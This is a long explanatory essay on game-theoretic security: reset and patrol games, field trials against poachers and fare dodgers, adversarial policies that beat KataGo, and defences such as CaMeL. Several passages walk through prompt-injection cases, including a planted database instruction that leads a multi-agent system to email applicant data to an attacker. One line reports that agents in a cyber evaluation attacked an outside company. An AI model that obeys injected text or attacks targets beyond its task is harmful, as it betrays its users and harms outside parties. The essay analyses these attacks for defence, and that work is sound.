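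Suppose the company resets a server's credentials at regular intervals. Each reset takes effort that the company values at 2 days of control of the server, and each attack takes effort that the attacker values at 8 days. Neither knows the other's timing. If the company resets every *T* days and the attacker attacks less often than that, an attack comes on average halfway between two resets and gives the attacker *T*/2 days of control. Attacking is worthwhile only if *T*/2 is more than 8.

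In equilibrium, the company resets every 16 days and the attacker moves every 64 days. The attacker has control one-eighth of the time and breaks even. The company has control seven-eighths of the time, and its resets cost the equivalent of one-eighth, so its payoff is 0.75. If it can commit to resetting every 15 days, the attacker drops out and the company's payoff rises to 0.87.

FlipIt is general-sum because moves are costly. With fixed schedules, however, each player's costs depend only on its own schedule, so a zero-sum game has the same equilibria. As in the monitoring game, the zero-sum version does not show the benefit of deterrence.

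Regular resets are dangerous if the attacker can learn the schedule. By moving just after each reset, it gets almost 15 days of control for a cost of 8, and the company hardly ever has control. Van Dijk and colleagues show that random intervals help against such an attacker. If a reset is equally likely at every moment and the average interval is still 15 days, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Its best plan is then to move about every 27 days, which gives it control 47 per cent of the time. To drive the attacker out, the company would have to reset more often than every 8 days on average.

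"FlipIt: The Game of 'Stealthy Takeover'" advises defenders to plan for repeated loss of control and to make sure that retaking control requires far fewer resources than seizing it. This advice suits a server or an AI agent's account, which the company can take back, but not stolen model weights, because the thief still has a copy after the company resets its credentials.

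## Do real attackers behave as the equilibrium predicts?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the attacker finds its best response and plays it. Police forces and park rangers have planned real patrols on this assumption, or a relaxed version of it, since 2007. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reviews the patrol-planning programs, which solve Stackelberg security games. The researchers who built the programs also ran most of the evaluations.

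In each program, the defender has fewer patrols than targets. The program searches for the coverage that leaves the defender best off when the attacker responds by choosing its preferred target, then draws each day's patrol at random from that solution.

Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR in 2007 to decide which terminals to patrol. Airport safety experts supplied the payoffs, which they based on how many people an attack could kill. IRIS has assigned air marshals to flights since 2009, a harder problem because each marshal must return to where they started. PROTECT schedules US Coast Guard patrols, including the boats that escort ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. An attacker can strike a ferry at any moment of its journey, so the attacker's choices are continuous.

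Terrorist attacks are too rare to test these programs directly. If an airport would otherwise suffer one attack every 50 years, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one even if its new patrols achieve nothing. The agencies therefore relied on indirect evidence. Firearm and drug seizures rose at the airport after ARMOR arrived, and the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in port after PROTECT, with no extra boats or crews. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful. But smugglers may not respond to patrols as terrorists do, and other changes at the same time may have affected these results.

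*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a counter-terrorism exercise on the Los Angeles Metro. Eighty officers guarded ten stations, first on schedules written by people and then on schedules from a game-theoretic program. Observers filled in questionnaires every half hour and rated the program's schedules higher on 11 of 12 statements about security. However, nobody played the attacker, and the officers had already had three hours' practice when they switched to the program's schedules.

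### Fare dodgers in Los Angeles

Fare evasion is common enough to measure. Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro board without passing a gate, and officers check tickets on trains and in stations. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang et al., 2012) describes a program that randomises these checks. In early trials, events such as writing a citation disrupted four out of five schedules. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang et al., 2014) therefore adds delays to the model, so that an officer who misses a train can get a new schedule by phone.

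They tested this version over 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013. A team of two officers followed the game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on the other 10, without knowing which was which.

| | Game-theoretic schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Evaders caught per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught (%) | 16.0 | 15.7 |
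| Changes to the schedule at the officers' own wish | 0 | 8 |

The game-theoretic schedules caught 63 per cent more evaders, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the gain came from checking 59 per cent more passengers, which officers could do because the program sends them to busy trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule at the most crowded places might have done as well in such a short trial, but point out that passengers would eventually learn it.

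They also acknowledge that riders had too little time to observe the probabilities and respond to them. The trial therefore compared random patrols with a minimax strategy for a zero-sum game and didn't test the value of commitment. The number of evaders caught is also an ambiguous measure, because a schedule that frightened people into buying tickets would catch fewer.

In the simulations that preceded the trial, riders dodged the $1.50 fare whenever the expected fine was lower, and under random inspections about 80 per cent of them did so on the Red line. In the trial itself, officers on random schedules caught only 16 per cent of the passengers they checked. The comparison is rough, since the trial took place on the Blue line and its riders were used to ordinary inspections. Still, many real passengers probably pay out of honesty or habit, without comparing the fare with the expected fine.

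### Poachers

Poaching leaves more evidence than terrorism does. Rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses such records to predict where poachers will strike and to plan patrols. It learns a model of poachers' behaviour from the data rather than assuming that they always choose their best response.

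*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compares 41 predictive models and reports a one-month field test of the chosen model in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers went to two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as hotspots, and found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. Perrault and colleagues report that this was a better result than in 91 per cent of past months. In a later eight-month trial covering 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the model predicted high threat as where it predicted low threat.

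Xu, Gholami and colleagues (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019) consider the one-month test inconclusive because it had no control group, and note that only 9 per cent of the areas in the later trial were high-risk. They ran larger trials in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, without telling the rangers how the model had rated each area. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre squares in which the rangers found signs of poaching.

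| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Srepok results are stronger evidence than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Murchison Falls trial, the rangers covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square but only 1.3 in each low-risk one, so they had more chance of finding poaching where the model predicted it. Per kilometre, they found poaching less often in the high-risk squares. In the first Srepok trial, they covered similar distances in both and found poaching only where the predicted risk was high or medium.

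These trials tested the predictions, not the patrol strategy. Xu and colleagues also report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions improves snare detection by 30 per cent on average, but they calculated that figure by scoring the planned patrols with the model itself.

Poachers seem to respond to patrols, though slowly. When rangers patrol one area more, poaching tends to fall there in the next period and rise in neighbouring areas.

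### An attacker who sometimes chooses badly

A model of such attackers should let them prefer better targets without always choosing the best. The usual one is quantal response, in which the attacker picks target *i* with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}},$$

where *u*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*. At *λ* = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as *λ* grows it comes closer to a perfect best response. With *λ* = 1, a target worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be the choice. The units now matter. Doubling all the payoffs leaves a Nash equilibrium unchanged, but here it has the same effect as doubling *λ*.

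In the reversed-value game, the fraud ring expects 6*p* from the logs and 3(1 − *p*) from the weights when the monitor is on the weights a share *p* of the time. It therefore takes the logs with probability

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(9p-3)}},$$

and the company's expected loss is 3*pq* + 6(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

At the equilibrium coverage of one-third, the two targets are worth the same to the ring, so it splits its attacks evenly whatever the value of *λ*. The company loses an average of 1 per attack on the logs and 4 per attack on the weights, or 2.5 overall. Watching the weights 35 per cent of the time steers a perfectly rational ring to the logs, but if *λ* = 1, the company's expected loss is still 2.37. The minimax coverage of two-thirds keeps the expected loss at 2 against any attacker. With *λ* = 1, the company does best to watch the weights about 52 per cent of the time, which lowers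 the expected loss to 1.77.

| *λ* | Best share of time on the weights (%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 52 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 47 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 41 | 1.30 |
| Perfect best response | just above 33 | just above 1.00 |

When *λ* is 0.5 or higher, the company loses less to a more rational fraud ring, because the ring more reliably attacks the asset the company minds losing least. A company that prepares for *λ* = 1 and meets a perfectly rational ring loses 1.56, less than it expected. But misjudging what the attacker wants is dangerous. If the attacker is after the weights, the company loses 2.88 with 52 per cent coverage, compared with 2 under minimax.

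### Fitting a model to people

Researchers have tested such defences in computer games where people play the attacker. Rong Yang, Milind Tambe and co-authors found in 2011 that defences based on quantal response did better than those that assumed a perfect best response. In 2012, James Pita and co-authors did better still without fitting any model of the attacker, by limiting how much the defender could lose for each unit of payoff the attacker gave up. A year later, Thanh Nguyen and co-authors beat that result with a fitted model that replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a "subjective utility", a weighted sum of features such as the coverage, the reward and the penalty. The weights allow for people who, for instance, worry more about getting caught than the odds justify. But players in these games don't risk prison, and real criminals may weigh the same features differently.

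Early versions of PAWS modelled poachers using subjective utility, an approach that was only partly successful on real data, according to Perrault and colleagues. Nguyen et al. (2016) criticise the subjective utility model for relying on three or four features, and add a model of how often rangers overlook signs of poaching. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) tested the subjective utility model on 655 recorded attacks in Queen Elizabeth park. A more flexible model, which doesn't assume a particular formula for the poachers' choices, predicted the number of attacks on each area more accurately. The records are poor evidence of what poachers were responding to, because they include only attacks that rangers found, and the researchers had to estimate patrol probabilities from past patrols.

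Quantal response is only one of several theories of human error, and the choice between them can change the advice. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes an alternative called anchoring, in which people see probabilities as closer to equal than they are. Suppose the fraud ring sees every probability as halfway between its true value and one-half. If the company watches the weights one-sixth of the time, the ring believes the share is one-third. If the company watches them slightly more than one-sixth of the time, the ring attacks the logs instead, and the company loses only about 0.5. But if the ring sees the true probabilities, it attacks the weights at the same coverage, and the company loses about 5.

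Żychowski and Mańdziuk avoid choosing a theory of how attackers err by training a neural network on 5,000 past defences and their outcomes for each game. They report better results than existing methods on 90 randomly generated games. But their attackers were simulated and followed the same theory of error in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the method would predict people.

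An attacker can also exploit a fitted model. Suppose the company estimates *λ* by watching the ring's attacks while it splits the monitor's time evenly. The ring could earn 3 per attack by taking the logs, but it chooses at random instead and earns 2.25. The company concludes that *λ* is 0 and moves the monitor permanently to the weights, expecting to lose 1.5 per attack. The ring then takes the logs every time, gaining 6 per attack while the company loses 3. If the company had known that the ring was rational, the ring would have gained only about 2. One attack after the deception makes up for what the ring gave up in five attacks during it. The company can limit its loss to 2 per attack on the logs by never watching the weights more than two-thirds of the time.

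Playing an equilibrium strategy against people is riskier in some games than in others. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews experiments in which software negotiated with people. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, a program that followed its equilibrium strategy never compromised, and its human opponents often grew frustrated and left without an agreement. In another game, which hundreds of people played, the equilibrium program did worse than human players because most people rejected its selfish final offers. A program that had learned how people respond to offers did better than both the human players and the equilibrium program.

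In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes can't raise a minimax defender's expected loss above the value of the game. But in negotiation, which is general-sum, a person who turns down a reasonable offer hurts both sides.

### Do automated attackers come closer?

Software can try far more attacks than a person and keep better track of the results, so an automated attacker might behave as if it had a high *λ*. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest this. Liu and colleagues' attacker relied mostly on one tactic when its defender was fixed, which is consistent with having found a best response, though it may have got stuck on a tactic that was merely good. Kurakin and colleagues' stronger attacker got past every defender more often than their weaker one did. In both cases, the attacker learned by trial and error against a defence that stayed the same. It would have less to learn from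 if it had few tries or the defence changed every day.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate question of how language models choose when they can read the payoffs. It gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each built on one of six simple two-player games. The most common game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision.

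A player who always chose the best response would never cooperate in these scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of them, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. The average over all 15 models was 47 per cent.

The models probably didn't misread the payoffs. In the scenarios where the same action was best for both players, every model chose it at least 96 per cent of the time. A more likely explanation is that some models consider the harm their choice would do to others, as their developers trained them to. If so, the payoffs they act on differ from those in the story. A criminal could change this by instructing the model to consider only its own side's gain, or by using a model without safety training, so a high rate of cooperation here should do little to reassure defenders.

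None of the six games is zero-sum or has an attacker and a defender, so the results don't give a value of *λ* for an AI attacker. A more direct test would be to tell a model the monitoring probabilities in the reversed-value game, ask it to earn as much as possible for the fraud ring, and count how often it picked the logs. With *λ* = 1, it would pick them 50 per cent of the time at a coverage of one-third, 82 per cent at one-half and 95 per cent at two-thirds. A perfect best responder would pick them every time once coverage passed one-third.

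Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't tell the company what its attacker wants, since that depends on who is using the model.

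## What if the model leaves out some of the attacker's moves?

The minimax guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker wants or how well it chooses, but only for attacks in the payoff table. It puts no limit on the loss from an attack the analyst left out.

Leaving out an attack can make the defender look safer than she is, but never less safe. Extra options can't hurt the attacker, so the real game is worth at least as much to him as the analyst's version. Leaving out one of the defender's options is a milder mistake because her guarantee still holds, though she might have found a better one.

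### A forgotten asset

Suppose the company in the two-asset game also has a signing key, which marks its software updates as genuine. It would lose 10 if the key were stolen, but the analyst forgot to include the key in the game. The company watches the weights two-thirds of the time and the logs one-third, and believes that no attack can make it lose more than 2 on average. An attacker who takes the key makes it lose 10, because the company never watches the key.

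Suppose the table also includes the key. If the monitor covers the weights a share *p* of the time and the key the rest, the expected loss is 6(1 − *p*) from an attack on the weights and 10*p* from an attack on the key. The two losses are equal, at 3.75, when *p* = 0.375. An attack on the logs causes a loss of only 3 even when they are unmonitored, so the company should stop monitoring them.

| Asset | Loss if stolen | Time monitored, key left out (%) | Time monitored, key included (%) | Expected loss from an attack, key included |
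|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 3.75 |
| Logs | 3 | 33.3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Signing key | 10 | 0 | 62.5 | 3.75 |

The advice about the logs has reversed, although nothing about the logs has changed. A company that had bought extra equipment to monitor them would have wasted its money.

How much the omission matters depends on the value of the forgotten asset. If it is worth 2 or less, the original strategy is still best, as with the folder of slides. If it is worth between 2 and 6, all three assets need some monitoring, and the logs' share shrinks as the forgotten asset's value rises. If it is worth more than 6, the logs get no monitoring. An analyst who doubts that her list is complete can at least work out how valuable a missing asset would have to be to change her advice.

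### Moves that AI researchers leave out

The limit ε on changes to an image excludes rotations as well as stickers, because turning a photograph by a few degrees can change many of its pixels by far more than the limit allows. A classifier's accuracy under attacks within ε is therefore little evidence of how well it works when the camera is tilted. A researcher can add rotations to the game, but other moves may still be missing, and an attacker needs only one that the defence doesn't cover. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, describes how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, researchers then devised attacks that take several steps, and others proposed a defence against those, which also failed.

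The judge can also cause the omission, as in the self-play training described earlier. If the judge reads only an agent's final message, for example, deleting the user's files along the way doesn't count as harm.

Test designers can also overlook moves. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation that July had attacked an outside company, a move the test had not provided for.

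### Nearly optimal against whom?

Researchers can rarely solve large games exactly, so they settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The usual measure of a single strategy is its exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can get by playing a best response. If the company watches the weights 40 per cent of the time and the key 60 per cent, the attacker can get 3.6 from the weights or 4 from the key. The value of the game is 3.75, so the exploitability is 4 − 3.75 = 0.25, which the company could probably accept.

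The company's original strategy has an exploitability of 0 in the two-asset table but 6.25 in the three-asset game. A low figure is reassuring only if the calculation covers every reply the attacker could make. In a large game no one can check them all, so researchers instead train an attacker and report how well it does. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, which a better attacker may raise.

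### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, an opponent who makes only legal moves can use a strategy that a program has never faced. Go should be a favourable case for the zero-sum model, because one player's win is the other's loss, the rules list every legal move, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. But a strategy for Go has to cover about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program meets only a tiny fraction of them in training.

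In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search, measured in "visits" per move, then looks ahead through possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights.

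The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched program, exploits a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97 per cent of its games to this adversary. With ten million visits, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only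 one move before losing the ring.

Amateurs beat the adversary at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

If the two sides take black and white equally often, the game is symmetric and its value is a 50 per cent chance of winning. KataGo's loss rate of 97 per cent therefore puts its exploitability at 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50.

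### Why self-play didn't find it

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In practice, a program that plays itself always meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If KataGo misjudges rings, so does its opponent, which therefore doesn't target that weakness. The mistake rarely loses either side a game, so training does little to correct it.

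Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give a similar explanation and test a rival one. KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault might lie in its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and the rule might fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games. Self-play is therefore the likelier cause, though they didn't test a strong program trained in another way, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

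They also tested two kinds of extra training. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later added positions from newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues used a more thorough method for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won.

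| Program | Visits per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
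| Vision transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78 |

The fourth row comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own summary of the research. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, given a modest amount of search, so play didn't cycle as it can in matching pennies. But there was always another variation of the attack. Most of the successful attacks still captured a ring, and differed in its size and shape or in the stones inside it. KataGo's developer made the same point about two attacks that had looked new, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo seems to learn to defend against one version at a time, although a human beginner can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

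In one new attack, which didn't use a ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it did less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks require more computing power. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, but it won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The attacker that won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits needed 26 per cent of that computing power. This might satisfy a defender whose opponents have little computing power.

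More recent work tries to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations where an existing program plays badly, without training an adversary. It works with any type of program.

### Adding moves one at a time

The double oracle algorithm is a systematic way to extend an incomplete table. It solves a small version of the game, asks for each side's best response from the full set of moves, adds any response that improves on the current solution, and solves again. In the three-asset game it works like this:

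1. The table starts with the weights and the logs. The solution is the familiar one, with a value of 2. The attacker's best response among all three assets is to take the key for a gain of 10, so the key joins the attacker's list.
2. The company's list doesn't yet include watching the key. The attacker takes it every time, and the value rises to 10. The company's best response is to watch the key, so this joins its list.
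3. The solution now watches the weights 37.5 per cent of the time and the key 62.5 per cent, with a value of 3.75. Neither side has a better response, so the algorithm stops.

In a game with thousands of moves, the algorithm may finish with only a few in the table, but it doesn't always save work. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the game. For one class of games, in which play lasts many steps and each player sees only part of what is going on, this can happen no matter how the algorithm breaks ties. For games written out as trees, their proof applies only if the algorithm breaks ties unluckily.

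In security, finding the best response is the harder part. If the search in the first step had missed the key, the algorithm would have stopped there and reported a value of 2, with no sign that anything was wrong. In AI security, the search relies on an attack method such as PGD, a language model that writes jailbreaks, or a team of people. If that search finds no better response, one may still exist.

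Both Go papers suggest policy-space response oracles (PSRO), but neither tests it on Go. PSRO is a version of the algorithm for games too large to solve, and each new response is a newly trained network. The nine rounds of training were already similar, except that they concentrated on the latest opponent, whereas PSRO trains each new network against a mixture of earlier ones. The mixture might not have helped much, because KataGo rarely lost its ability to beat old adversaries. It needed a wider variety of new ones, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

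### Taking moves away

A defender can also redesign the system so that some attacks are impossible. If the company moves its signing key to a machine that no attacker can reach, the value of the three-asset game falls from 3.75 back to 2, so the change is worth up to 1.75 per attack. Moving the weights instead would lower the value to 2.31. Moving the logs would not lower it, because a capable attacker would not attack them anyway.

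CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors proposed in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection by using two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the emails, web pages or documents that an attacker might have written. It writes a short program that lists the tools the agent will use, in order, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program. The second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call.

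Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the notes can't add a second email to the program, because the program was complete before either model read the notes. The defender doesn't have to recognise the instruction, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. The attacker can still corrupt the summary. If the colleague's address comes from the notes, the attacker can change that too, and then the company's protection depends on whether it has written a good policy.

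Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the share of tasks completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using a language model to revise each injection based on how often it worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. I give more weight to this comparison because it uses adaptive attacks and more recent models, although some of its authors helped build three of the rival defences.

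Some of the drawbacks of such designs are hard to avoid. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change an address to a given street leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever can edit the list choose the actions. With no defence, injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on open-ended requests like the to-do list, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent on the two more specific kinds.

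Progent and a similar defence called DRIFT kept the attack success rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request. On many of the open-ended requests, they did so by allowing the agent only to read, so it could look at the to-do list but couldn't carry out any item that involved changing a file or sending a message. DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70 to 46 per cent. When the user wants the agent to follow instructions in outside text, the designer can't stop an attacker from using that text to direct the agent without also stopping the user from doing so.

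### When a removed move comes back

CaMeL's guarantee covers only a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, pass work to one another. In their example, a coordinating agent gets data on job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to a member of staff. The attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treat it as untrusted data. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user and also emails the data to the attacker.

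No agent broke its own rules, but the attack was outside the model because the model included only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data lacks the guarantee. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

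On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap and aims for it. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the loss is modest for the most capable models. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the results measure only how well it protects the agents' choice of actions.

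### When a language model writes the list

Analysts often describe an attacker's options with an attack graph, in which each node is a stage of an intrusion and each edge is a step from one stage to the next. An expert takes 30 to 90 minutes to draw one by hand for a single exercise. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) use a language model to produce one in less than a minute. Their system, G-CTR, works alongside an AI agent that carries out penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts).

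G-CTR turns the agent's log into a graph and solves a zero-sum game on it. The attacker moves along a path towards a target, the defender chooses which node to inspect without knowing where the attacker is, and the payoff is the attacker's chance of reaching the target. G-CTR then adds a short summary of the equilibrium to the agent's instructions. It repeats this about every 80 tool calls.

They ran the agent 44 times against one practice target with a well-known vulnerability. Some runs had no digest, some had a digest generated by fixed rules, and some had one written by a language model.

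| Guidance | Successful runs | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3 |
| Equilibrium, digest written by rules | 3 of 15 | 20.0 |
| Equilibrium, digest written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, adding the digest raises success from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent, but those figures compare the two digests. The better digest produced four more successes than no guidance. If the digest had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 11 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

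The results also don't show that the game theory helped. Both digests came from the same kind of equilibrium calculation, and the one written by rules added only one success. Most of the improvement appeared when a language model wrote the digest, and an agent might benefit from a good summary of its progress even if the summary left out the equilibrium. Testing this would have required a fourth group, in which a language model summarised only the log.

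In contests between teams of agents, those with a guided defender did better than those with a guided attacker. On one challenge, teams with a guided defender won 57 per cent of matches and lost 29 per cent against unguided teams, while teams with a guided attacker won 33 per cent and lost 43 per cent. The percentages imply only about 20 matches per pairing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that guided attackers kept trying paths that no longer worked, which would mean the graph was out of date.

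Seven of the nine authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops the testing agent and the language model used in these experiments. That is a reason to want an independent replication before relying on the paper's claim of a "breakthrough".

The graphs contained only 70 to 90 per cent of the nodes that human experts identified. In two of the five exercises where the paper compares expert and model graphs, the expert marked two nodes as vulnerable and each of the five language models marked only one. G-CTR also limits every graph to 25 nodes, partly to discourage the model from inventing nodes.

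One missing edge in the graph can reverse the result. Suppose an attacker can reach the target through either of two servers, and the defender can inspect only one but always catches an attacker who goes through it. The defender should choose the server at random, which gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance of success. If the graph lacks the edge from the second server to the target, it shows only one path, so the equilibrium is to inspect the first server every time. The attacker's calculated chance of success is then 0, but a real attacker who uses the second server succeeds every time.

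G-CTR reports a value of 0 whenever it finds only one path. It also returns 0 when the starting point leads straight to a vulnerable node, because there is nowhere in between to inspect, even though the attacker can reach that node unobstructed. A defender who sees a 0 should check the graph for missing edges before trusting the result. The agent's log is unlikely to reveal them, since it mostly records what the agent tried.

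## What if there are many attackers and many defenders?

The attackers a company faces usually threaten other companies too. Thieves blocked by one company's monitor can rob a competitor instead, and a breach at a supplier can spread to the company however well it guards its own assets. Each theft may still be zero-sum between thief and victim, but the victim's loss depends partly on what other defenders do.

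Adding a third player can remove some of the properties that make it easy to give advice on two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, gives a three-player example that we can retell with one attacker and two firms. The attacker chooses an email attack or a web attack and uses it against both firms. Firm A can block only email attacks. Firm B can block either kind, but not both at once. A firm wins 1 from the attacker if it blocks the attack and loses 1 if it doesn't.

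If Firm B blocks web attacks, every attack gets past exactly one firm, so the attacker breaks even with either kind of attack. In one equilibrium, the attacker always uses the web, Firm A loses 1 and Firm B wins 1. In another, the attacker chooses between the two kinds by tossing a coin, and both firms average zero. The game therefore has no single value for either firm.

Firm B's cautious strategy is to toss a coin too, which guarantees it an average of zero. But no equilibrium includes that strategy. If Firm B used it, the attacker would always attack through the web, which Firm A can't block, and Firm B would then do better to block web attacks every time. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the cautious strategy is always an equilibrium strategy.

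Some useful properties of two-player zero-sum games still hold with more players. Cai and colleagues prove that linear programming finds an equilibrium when each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games and all players' payoffs add up to zero. In these games, the players' average strategies also approach an equilibrium if every player uses a no-regret algorithm.

### Protection that moves the attack

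After British cash machines began checking the chips on bank cards, criminals kept cloning the cards and used them at foreign machines that lacked the check. The poachers described earlier reacted similarly, moving into areas next to those that rangers had started to patrol.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) shows how this displacement can make defenders spend too much. Suppose ten firms each have an asset worth 6, and protecting it all the time costs 1. One attacker sees how often each firm protects its asset and attacks the least protected one, choosing at random if several are tied. The attacker gains whatever the victim loses.

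If all ten firms protect their assets half the time, each has a one in ten chance of being the target and then a one in two chance of losing 6, for an expected loss of 0.3. A firm that adds one percentage point of protection pays 0.01 more and avoids the 0.3 expected loss, because the attacker targets another firm. The other nine have the same incentive, so protection keeps rising until every firm protects its asset all the time. Together they pay 10 to prevent a theft that would have cost one of them 6. A single owner of all ten assets would leave them unprotected and accept the loss.

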